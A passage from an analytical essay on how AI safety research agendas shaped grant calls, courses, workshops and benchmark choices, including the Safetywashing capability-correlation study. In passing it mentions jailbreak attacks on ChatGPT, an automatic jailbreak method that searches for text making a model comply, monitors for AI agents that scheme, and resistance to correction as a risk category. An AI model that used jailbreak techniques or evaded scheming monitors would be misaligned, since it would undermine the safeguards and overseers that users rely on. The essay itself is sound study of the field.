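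The largest omission is security. The call explicitly excludes research on protecting systems against adversaries, the subject of half the paper's section on robustness, and presumably much of the work on backdoors. NSF gave no reason, though it funds security research through other programmes. The call also omits systemic safety, another of the paper's areas, and does not mention teaching systems human values as a goal for researchers.

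NSF also added its own requirement that every proposal define safety for the whole system in plain English, list the assumptions it made about the environment, and explain how the researchers would establish that the system was safe. This requirement is closer to formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, than to anything in "Unsolved Problems".

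### The eleven projects

The people who shaped the call had much less control over who got the money. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the reviews and read the panels' summaries, but NSF alone chose the winners. NSF had planned about nine awards a year. Five of the smaller grants and four of the larger ones, all at their maximum size, would have totaled exactly $10 million. In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects.

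The table sorts them by the paper's four areas. NSF published only a short summary of each, so several placements are debatable.

| Project | Institutions | Nearest area |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting data unlike the training data | Wisconsin–Madison | Monitoring |
| A supervisor that watches robots and intervenes | Princeton | Monitoring |
| Power systems in rare or unexpected events | Virginia Tech, Berkeley | Robustness |
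| Control systems that adapt to unknown obstacles | Illinois, South Carolina | Robustness |
| Balancing risk against learning in unknown environments | Pennsylvania, Berkeley | Robustness |
| Stress tests for self-driving cars | Virginia | Robustness |
| Safety assessment of autonomous systems | Nebraska, Augusta | Robustness |
| Reinforcement learning based on the spread of outcomes | Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Robustness or alignment |
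| Reinforcement learning with guarantees and constraints | Pennsylvania | Robustness or alignment |
| Checks and fail-safes for generative AI | Harvard | Alignment |
| Safety constraints on AI that generates sequences | UCLA, Illinois | Alignment |

The two reinforcement-learning projects are hard to classify because the paper discusses training systems to obey constraints as part of alignment, while most people who work on such guarantees would probably call it robustness. Either way, robustness has the most projects and systemic safety has none. None of the summaries mentions interpretability, although the call invited it.

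The mix of winning projects is a little surprising, because Hendrycks and his coauthors wrote their map partly in response to large models such as GPT-3. Only the Harvard and UCLA projects are plainly about generative AI, and at least five of the others concern robots, vehicles, power grids or other autonomous systems. A panel could have chosen many of the same projects under a call written by control engineers who had never seen the map. This limits the case that the map influenced funding, since a call can open with sentences borrowed from it without changing which projects win.

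*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) supports this reading. It came out of a meeting that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania for holders of these grants and other AI safety researchers. According to the report, most of the grant-holders came from control theory, formal methods, or research on systems that combine software with physical machinery. The organisers invited specialists in language models and learning theory to widen the discussion, and devoted one of the four working groups to attacks and defences, which NSF had excluded from the grants.

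The workshop report also repeats the call's sentence about accuracy, efficiency and scalability almost word for word, replacing "extreme events" with "unexpected situations". None of its 16 references is to an agenda map. The closest is a benchmark by Mazeika, Hendrycks and others for attacks on language models. By 2025, a line from the conclusion of "Unsolved Problems" had reached a new research agenda, very likely through the call rather than directly from the paper. The matching wording doesn't show that anyone who wrote the report had read the paper.

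### Prizes and grants with similar names

SafeBench, a competition for new safety tests, has an even clearer link to the 2021 paper. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks co-founded, ran it with money from the funder Schmidt Sciences. The announcement, *$250K in Prizes*, divides entries into robustness, monitoring, alignment and safety applications. It describes monitoring in the same words as the paper's summary table, and its description of alignment differs by one word. The only new name is "safety applications", which replaces "systemic safety".

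Nearly a hundred teams or individuals entered the competition. AI Safety Newsletter's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring* reports eight winners, three of whom received $50,000 each, which left $100,000 for the other five. The map shaped this competition, but that is unsurprising, because an organisation will naturally use its co-founder's categories. Schmidt Sciences might well have paid for a competition with other headings, since it was buying a set of benchmarks, and most good benchmarks would fit under several schemes.

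In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, invited applications for grants in "systemic AI safety". "Unsolved Problems" had used a similar term, "systemic safety", to mean machine learning tools for purposes such as cyberdefence. The institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* instead defines its subject as protecting the social systems and critical infrastructure in which people use AI. A program that detects intruders in a hospital's network could fit both definitions, but a study of how the public comes to trust genuine news would fit only the British one.

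The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* justified the programme by arguing that risks depend on the surrounding systems as well as on the models. This argument is much closer to DeepMind's work on social harm than to Hendrycks. The guidance for applicants, *Examples of systemic AI safety projects and focus areas* (2024), explicitly relates the field to safety engineering and to a 2023 publication by Weidinger and colleagues, almost certainly their paper on sociotechnical evaluation. In its misinformation example, finding ways to build users' trust in legitimate material is in scope, but training a model to be more factual is not. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues had also looked beyond the model for remedies to misinformation.

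The guidance cites the work as related research, alongside decades of engineering research on whole systems. The citation shows that the officials knew the work, but not that it gave them the idea, so the link is real but modest. The sums were larger than in the prize competition. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* lists £4 million for the first phase and £8.5 million in total. The institute expected to make about 20 grants at first.

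The same institute later opened a Challenge Fund with four priorities, which UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches challenge fund* lists as safeguards against misuse, control protocols, alignment and resilience. The 2021 roadmap also has four categories, but this similarity does not show that it influenced the fund, since the two have no phrases or people in common. One could match control with monitoring and resilience with systemic safety. However, the fund defines alignment by human intentions, while the roadmap refers to human values, and the roadmap does not develop the idea of safeguards that hold against a hostile model.

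### Funders with their own lists

Sometimes the funder's list came first. AI2050, a five-year, $125 million programme funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, is built on ten "hard problems" that people must solve for AI to have gone well by 2050. The problems include assuring the performance of AI systems, aligning their goals with human ones, and dealing with economic and geopolitical disruption. The programme drew on earlier research and many conversations with experts, but that description is too vague to connect it with any particular map.

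*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) then surveyed the ten problems, reviewing recent literature and giving a research agenda for each. Leech also compiled the 2023 inventory, but the funder supplied the headings for this survey. The first problem is how to make AI more capable, which a safety map would exclude under the strict rule against capabilities externalities.

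In December 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment grants, a $10 million programme that followed the company's own research. One topic was weak-to-strong generalization, which OpenAI had just introduced and the RICE survey soon added. If the survey and the grants are connected at all, it is because the survey was updated to cover OpenAI's work.

The AI Safety Fund's categories don't match those of any of the maps. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies set up, ran separate funding calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total. One was Apollo Research, which received a grant for monitors that work from the outside to detect scheming by AI agents. That project would fit under monitoring on the 2021 roadmap, so a funder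 can pay for work recommended in a map without using the map's categories.

### Open Philanthropy in 2021 and 2025

Open Philanthropy also ran two large calls, which are a useful check on the NSF case because Open Philanthropy chose the topics itself. The *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, which Asya Bergal and Nick Beckstead published in October 2021, asked for work in four directions: measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and truthful and honest AI. Jacob Steinhardt, a coauthor of "Unsolved Problems", helped write the first, which covers reward hacking, goals that generalise wrongly and capabilities that emerge unexpectedly. "Unsolved Problems" also covers all three.

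The timing makes borrowing unlikely, however. The paper and the call came out in the same autumn, and *Provide feedback on Open Philanthropy's AI alignment RFP*, an earlier draft of the call, had asked for comments but warned that the research directions were unlikely to change. Bergal and Beckstead were concerned that human evaluators might give poor feedback, and that a model might competently pursue the wrong objective outside its training conditions. These concerns are close to the outer and inner alignment problems of 2019, so they predate both documents. The simplest explanation for the overlap is that Steinhardt and the others were drawing on the same discussions.

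Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* records about $14.5 million in awards in April 2022, a figure Open Philanthropy later raised to $15.7 million. Of the 23 named recipients, eight worked on truthful and honest AI, seven on human feedback and five on interpretability. Only two worked on Steinhardt's research direction, and one fell outside all four directions. David Krueger, who had already co-written ARCHES, received funding for truthful and honest AI before he co-wrote "Foundational Challenges". Hendrycks also had Open Philanthropy's support before his map appeared.

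Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) was much larger, with about $40 million for 21 research areas. The areas fall into five groups: adversarial machine learning, sophisticated misbehaviour in language models, model transparency, theoretical grounds for trust, and a catch-all group for new approaches. None of the earlier maps divides the field this way. Open Philanthropy chose the areas with its technical advisors and admitted that the list was biased towards subjects its grant evaluators knew. Like NSF, it put safety ahead of security in describing its interest in jailbreaks, and it preferred to fund research on inputs that set off bad behaviour by accident. It also set a high bar for conceptual research, including work on the nature of agency, because it might be unable to tell good proposals from bad ones.

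The RICE survey and "Foundational Challenges" appeared too late to affect NSF's call or Open Philanthropy's first one, so the 2025 call is a better place to look for their influence. Its detailed guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), refers to hundreds of papers and posts, but not to either work or the 2021 roadmap. Some topics do overlap. The guide suggests using small models to test whether learning from a prompt is really learning, which is close to the first of the eighteen challenges, and it calls for research on hidden messages between models. It cites the original experiments for both topics. Evaluators who know the individual papers this well have little need of a survey to find topics. A funder with fewer specialists might rely on one more, and this is only one guide, so other calls may have cited either work.

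## What the maps did to research choices

Courses can influence newcomers earlier than grant calls, which mostly reach people who already run a laboratory. Hendrycks, the lead author of the 2021 roadmap, spent eight months developing the course described in *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*. Four of the course's seven sections are the roadmap's four areas, and the others cover background, hazard analysis, and existential risk.

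The course covers only areas with some experimental machine learning, which rules out agent foundations. Hendrycks also postponed the lecture on power aversion because there was so little empirical work on it. When a reader suggested adding a paper on goal misgeneralization, the course's creators replied that it would fit best in a lecture they hadn't released yet, and put it under emergent behaviour in the meantime. The course therefore presented goal misgeneralization as a monitoring problem, while the RICE survey puts it under distribution shift.

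### Students, workshops and websites

The course was first tried in 2022, in a paid summer programme mostly for undergraduates. The timetable in *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* set aside three of nine weeks for safety and followed the roadmap's order. In *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*, Woodside reports that more than 450 people applied and just over 100 got places. Of these, 63 graduated and 41 dropped out. The deep learning material was so hard that students spent only about two weeks on safety.

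Forty-four of the 63 graduates said the programme had made them think AI safety was more important, and one said the opposite. But only graduates answered the survey, and the organisers had advertised largely through effective altruism groups and forums. Most students already had some background in that movement, so their answers can't show whether the roadmap would persuade the sceptical machine learning researchers Hendrycks had in mind. Woodside planned to ask later what the students went on to do, which would be much better evidence.

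Later courses were of similar size or larger. The Center for AI Safety (2023) counted about 100 people in two online groups that took the same course, and the Center for AI Safety (2024) reported 240 participants in an online course the following year. The larger course probably used the centre's new textbook, which keeps the four areas but puts them in a single chapter on individual AI systems.

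The roadmap also defined the scope of a 2022 workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* lists the four areas and refers readers to the roadmap for an overview. The workshop offered $100,000 in prizes, half of it for researchers who explained how their work related to existential risk. This partly addressed the worry that researchers would work on the problems without considering the original reason for studying them, although they could write the explanation after finishing the project.

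Robustness was popular before the roadmap existed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019), 14 of the workshop's 35 accepted papers were about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, and only five were about long-term safety or value alignment. The December 2022 newsletter *ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety* summarises fifteen papers from a similar workshop at another large conference, and about six of them concern attacks or robustness.

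There is less evidence that the RICE survey was used in teaching. Ji and colleagues hoped it would be a starting point for AI researchers new to alignment, and set up a website with tutorials and collections of papers. The accompanying code repository, PKU-Alignment's *AlignmentSurvey* (2023), had 133 stars (roughly, bookmarks) by May 2025. It was last updated a day after it was created, though it directs visitors to the website. In January 2024, a Japanese reading group on artificial general intelligence worked through the survey's chapters on learning from feedback and distribution shift.

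DeepMind's list of misalignments reached at least one university. Slides for a Princeton University lecture in autumn 2022 divide misspecification into data, training process and distributional shift, as Kenton and colleagues had done. The slides also use the same two examples, the comparison of Q-learning with SARSA and GPT-3's answer about colorless green ideas, so the material was almost certainly borrowed.

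### Safety scores that follow general ability

In the 2021 roadmap, Hendrycks and his coauthors chose to concentrate on problems where greater capability would probably reduce safety, or which were likely to get harder during the decade. For several years people could only argue about which problems these were. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues tried to identify them by measurement. The title refers to presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety.

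They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics problems and exam questions. They put the tests on a common scale and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and a model's capabilities score is its value:

capabilities score = sum over the tests of (weight of the test × model's standardised score)

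Next they ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. If there are *n* models with no ties, and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Suppose five models have the same order on both lists except that the top two swap places. Then Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, or 90%. Ren and colleagues adjusted every benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to be less safe. They treated any correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

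| Area | Benchmark or measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Alignment with preferences | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Ethics | ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge | 82.2% |
| Ethics | MACHIAVELLI, which tests conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Ethics | Sycophancy, or repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| Bias | Three benchmarks | −37.3% to 33.2% |
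| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA and QuALITY | 77.7% and 88.8% |
| Calibration | Brier score | 95.5% |
| Calibration | Root-mean-square calibration error | 20.1% |
| Robustness | Older attacks on text | 45.8% to 81.5% |
| Robustness | Jailbreaks | −42.8% to −28.4% |
| Dangerous knowledge | Biology, chemistry and hacking | −87.5% to −81.1% |

The two calibration results differ because the Brier score also improves with accuracy. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. Both have a calibration error of zero, but in the simplest version of the Brier score, where lower is better, the first gets 0.09 and the second gets 0.24. A developer could therefore improve the Brier score by training a more accurate model without improving its calibration.

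The results support parts of the 2021 roadmap. More capability did not solve jailbreaks, and it made sycophancy worse. But robustness as a whole doesn't pass the test, because results on ImageNet-A, a set of naturally difficult photographs, had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary image recognition. Hendrycks helped create both ImageNet-A and ETHICS, so the method was at least not designed to favor its authors' earlier work. The robustness heading covers both problems that larger models would solve anyway and problems that they would not, so a researcher who picked it from the map could have been working on either kind.

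Ren and colleagues left much of the roadmap untested. They omitted transparency, anomaly detection and trojans, which make up most of monitoring, because these topics had no well-established benchmarks. They also did not test cyberdefence or ways to improve institutional decisions.

### Replies to the test

Ren and colleagues list arguments for and against most of the areas, under the heading "dubious intuitive arguments". Their list includes the risk of goal misgeneralization as an argument for alignment. The two preference benchmarks can't refute this argument because neither tests for it. Ren and colleagues accept that if such cases persist as models improve, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them. That is a good reason to build different benchmarks rather than abandon the problem.

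The result for scalable oversight is weaker still. GPQA is a set of very hard science questions meant to allow realistic experiments on whether experts can get truthful answers from a system that knows more than they do. Such an experiment measures how well the experts do with the system's help, not how well the model scores on its own, which naturally rises with its ability. Ren and colleagues respond that much of the work called scalable oversight has in practice become a search for better scores in mathematics and question answering. That complaint may be fair, but the correlation between GPQA scores and ability doesn't establish it.

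Another reply is that researchers can test a safety method on a single model, so that differences in general ability don't matter. Ren and colleagues doubt that people would stick to this. Their best example is BBQ, a bias test whose creators included unambiguous questions for comparison. Scores on these questions correlate 76.8% with capability, yet Google DeepMind reported them as a safety measure.

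The sample is also small. Even if all 26 models were independent, a measured correlation of 33% could reflect a true value anywhere from about −10% to 65%, and many of the models are related. Correlations measured near the 40% boundary could therefore truly lie on either side of it, although the highest correlations are hard to explain by chance. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and Ren and colleagues advise repeating the measurements as training methods change.

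The recommendation that safety researchers move away from properties that will improve with scale is reasonable for someone worried mainly about future systems. But people already use current systems, and a better chatbot next year won't help a patient who has an aneurysm now.

### What academics were publishing

The inventories of agendas mostly began with people who already knew the alignment forums. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) began instead with Web of Science and Scopus, two large databases of mainly peer-reviewed work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched titles, abstracts and keywords for a term such as "machine learning" together with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", then narrowed the search with words for stages in a system's life, such as design, training and deletion. This produced 2,666 papers by November 2023. Following references to and from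 11 influential papers added 117 more.

They removed papers that weren't mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive, or applied only to one narrow use, then sorted the remaining 383 by the risk each addressed. The table lists the eight types of risk from most to least common, with the nearest area of the 2021 roadmap for each.

| Type of risk | Examples | Nearest roadmap area |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Mislabelled data, corrupted images | Robustness |
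| Lack of monitoring | Opaque models, privacy violations | Monitoring |
| System misspecification | Wrong requirements, slow retraining | Alignment, in part |
| Lack of control enforcement | Goals that differ from people's preferences | Alignment |
| Unsafe exploration | Agents that break constraints while learning | Alignment or robustness |
| Adversarial attacks | Altered inputs, poisoned data | Robustness |
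| Changing distributions | New environments | Robustness |
| Undesirable behaviour | Resistance to correction, self-modification | Alignment |

None of the maps specifies how much work each area should get, so academics had no exact proportions to follow. But the roadmap ranks its four areas equally, and the papers are far from evenly split among them. Three of the eight types, including the most common, belong under robustness. Systemic safety gets only a brief mention under control enforcement. Corrigibility and the existential risk papers are in the rarest type.

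The search explains some of this. "Robust" is a common word in statistics, where it often describes a method that copes with bad data, so the search was bound to favour papers on noise and outliers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also left out forum posts and most preprints, where much of the work on language models first appears. Their conclusion that AI safety extends well beyond existential risk is surely right about the peer-reviewed literature, but it doesn't show how common each concern is in the field as a whole. They acknowledge that their overview is incomplete.

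The review is also a limited test of the maps' influence. It closed in November 2023, days after the RICE survey appeared and five months before *Foundational Challenges*, so only the two DeepMind lists and the roadmap could realistically have influenced the papers it covered. Many of those 383 papers were older than all three.

### Adopting a map and merely citing it

Researchers may cite a map because they organised a project around it, or only to support an introductory claim that AI safety matters. *Alignment and Safety in Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, credits Amodei and colleagues with turning abstract concerns into concrete research directions, but that praise doesn't mean the survey uses their map.

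Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's 2025 review based its eight risk types on a DeepMind scheme, almost certainly the 2018 one by Ortega and Maini, which divides assurance into monitoring and enforcement. Because the review took its categories from the older scheme, the appearance of "lack of monitoring" in its results is not independent evidence that the scheme was right.

The following examples separate the two kinds of use.

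| Map | Work that adopted its categories | Work that cited it more generally |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's list of misalignments | Princeton University lecture | *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* |
| DeepMind's list of harms | *The AI risk repository* | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
| The 2021 roadmap | *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* | *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* |
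| The RICE survey | *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, in part | *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* |

These examples are not a random sample, so they can't show which use is more common, but they do show that the adopters differed. Outside researchers took up the list of harms, while the fullest adoption of the roadmap was at a workshop with close ties to its authors. *Foundational Challenges* is harder to assess in this way because its main product is a set of research questions. Its influence would appear in papers that answer those questions, and a student could answer one without using the eighteen headings.

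*Safetywashing* adopts the rule about capabilities externalities from the 2022 version of the roadmap, but not the four areas. It sorts its benchmarks under human values, truthfulness and security instead, so Hendrycks seems to have cared more about the rule than about the areas.

### Successor maps

The most prominent new map of 2025 was the Singapore Consensus, which came out of an international conference of AI scientists that April. It divides research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. Assessment resembles the assurance pillar of the RICE survey, development combines work that the 2021 roadmap split between robustness and alignment, and control includes much of what the roadmap called monitoring. Most of the older subjects remain, but they are arranged in a sequence from building a system to watching it in use.

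That arrangement suits governments and companies, which have to decide what to do at each stage, but it is less useful for explaining why a system misbehaves. As in the earlier RICE survey, the top level no longer distinguishes between outer and inner alignment.

Other recent maps divide the field differently. The NeurIPS tutorial *Human-AI Alignment* (December 2025) had parts on foundations, methods, practice and challenges, and placed extreme risks under challenges. Slides from NeurIPS (2025) summarise a paper by Hua Shen and colleagues, who sorted more than 400 alignment papers into 27 dimensions and judged several over-explored and many under-explored. They also count people learning to understand and adapt to AI as part of alignment. None of the maps from 2021 to 2024 has a top-level category for this, though DeepMind's list of harms has one for problems in how people interact with chatbots.

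The field shows no sign of settling on one way to divide up safety research. If the earlier taxonomies had strongly shaped how researchers think, later ones would probably have kept more of their headings.

### New models, jobs and computing power

The main rival explanation is that researchers changed topics because the models changed, laboratories hired for particular problems, and money and computing power became available. On this view, the maps mostly recorded these shifts rather than causing them. The two explanations predict different research choices on topics that a map favored but practical incentives did not, or the reverse.

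Jailbreaks are the clearest case, because a widely used chatbot with obvious weaknesses is enough to explain researchers' interest in them. The 2021 roadmap had no section on jailbreaks, but ChatGPT gained more than a million users in its first five days, and the newsletter *ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety* describes hundreds of them finding ways around its safeguards. In 2023, research by the Center for AI Safety produced automatic attacks that worked on several leading chatbots.

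Still, the older research was useful. Ren and colleagues point out that one automatic jailbreak method, which searches for a string of text that makes a model comply, corresponds to a standard attack on image classifiers. People who had studied adversarial robustness already knew how to run such a search. The roadmap may have helped keep them interested in safety, though the 2019 workshop suggests that many would have worked on it anyway.

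A heading on the field's best-known map was not enough to win scalable oversight wide support. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* made it a main heading in 2016, but in 2024 Ren and colleagues observed that it had gained significant support among effective altruist researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic and little from the wider AI research community. Power aversion also had a heading, yet in 2022 there was hardly any experimental work on it to include in a lecture. The map's creators later did some of the missing work themselves when the Center for AI Safety helped develop MACHIAVELLI, which measures power-seeking among other things.

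Training programmes can also direct people to research topics without any map. *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* (2023) reports that 60 newcomers to safety research worked with 15 mentors that summer. In such a programme, a newcomer's topic depends heavily on which mentors have places. The mentors may have read the maps, but they also have their own projects to get done.

Access to computing power is another constraint. By November 2023 the Center for AI Safety had given about 200 researchers free use of its computers for 63 safety projects. Of the laboratories that answered its survey, 70% said they could not have done their project at the same scale without this access. By the end of 2024 the Center had counted 109 papers from the scheme. Hendrycks directs the Center, so its view of what counts as safety research can affect which projects get done. But that influence comes from owning the computers,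 and a researcher could use them without having read the 2021 paper.

The rival explanation therefore accounts for most of the large shifts in research, including the rush to study jailbreaks and the recent changes of direction in interpretability teams. The maps more plausibly influenced smaller things, such as the order of topics in a course, the scope of a workshop, or the rule some researchers use to judge a benchmark. Nobody seems to have asked a broad sample of safety researchers why they chose their topics, so it is hard to say how many would have chosen differently without the maps.
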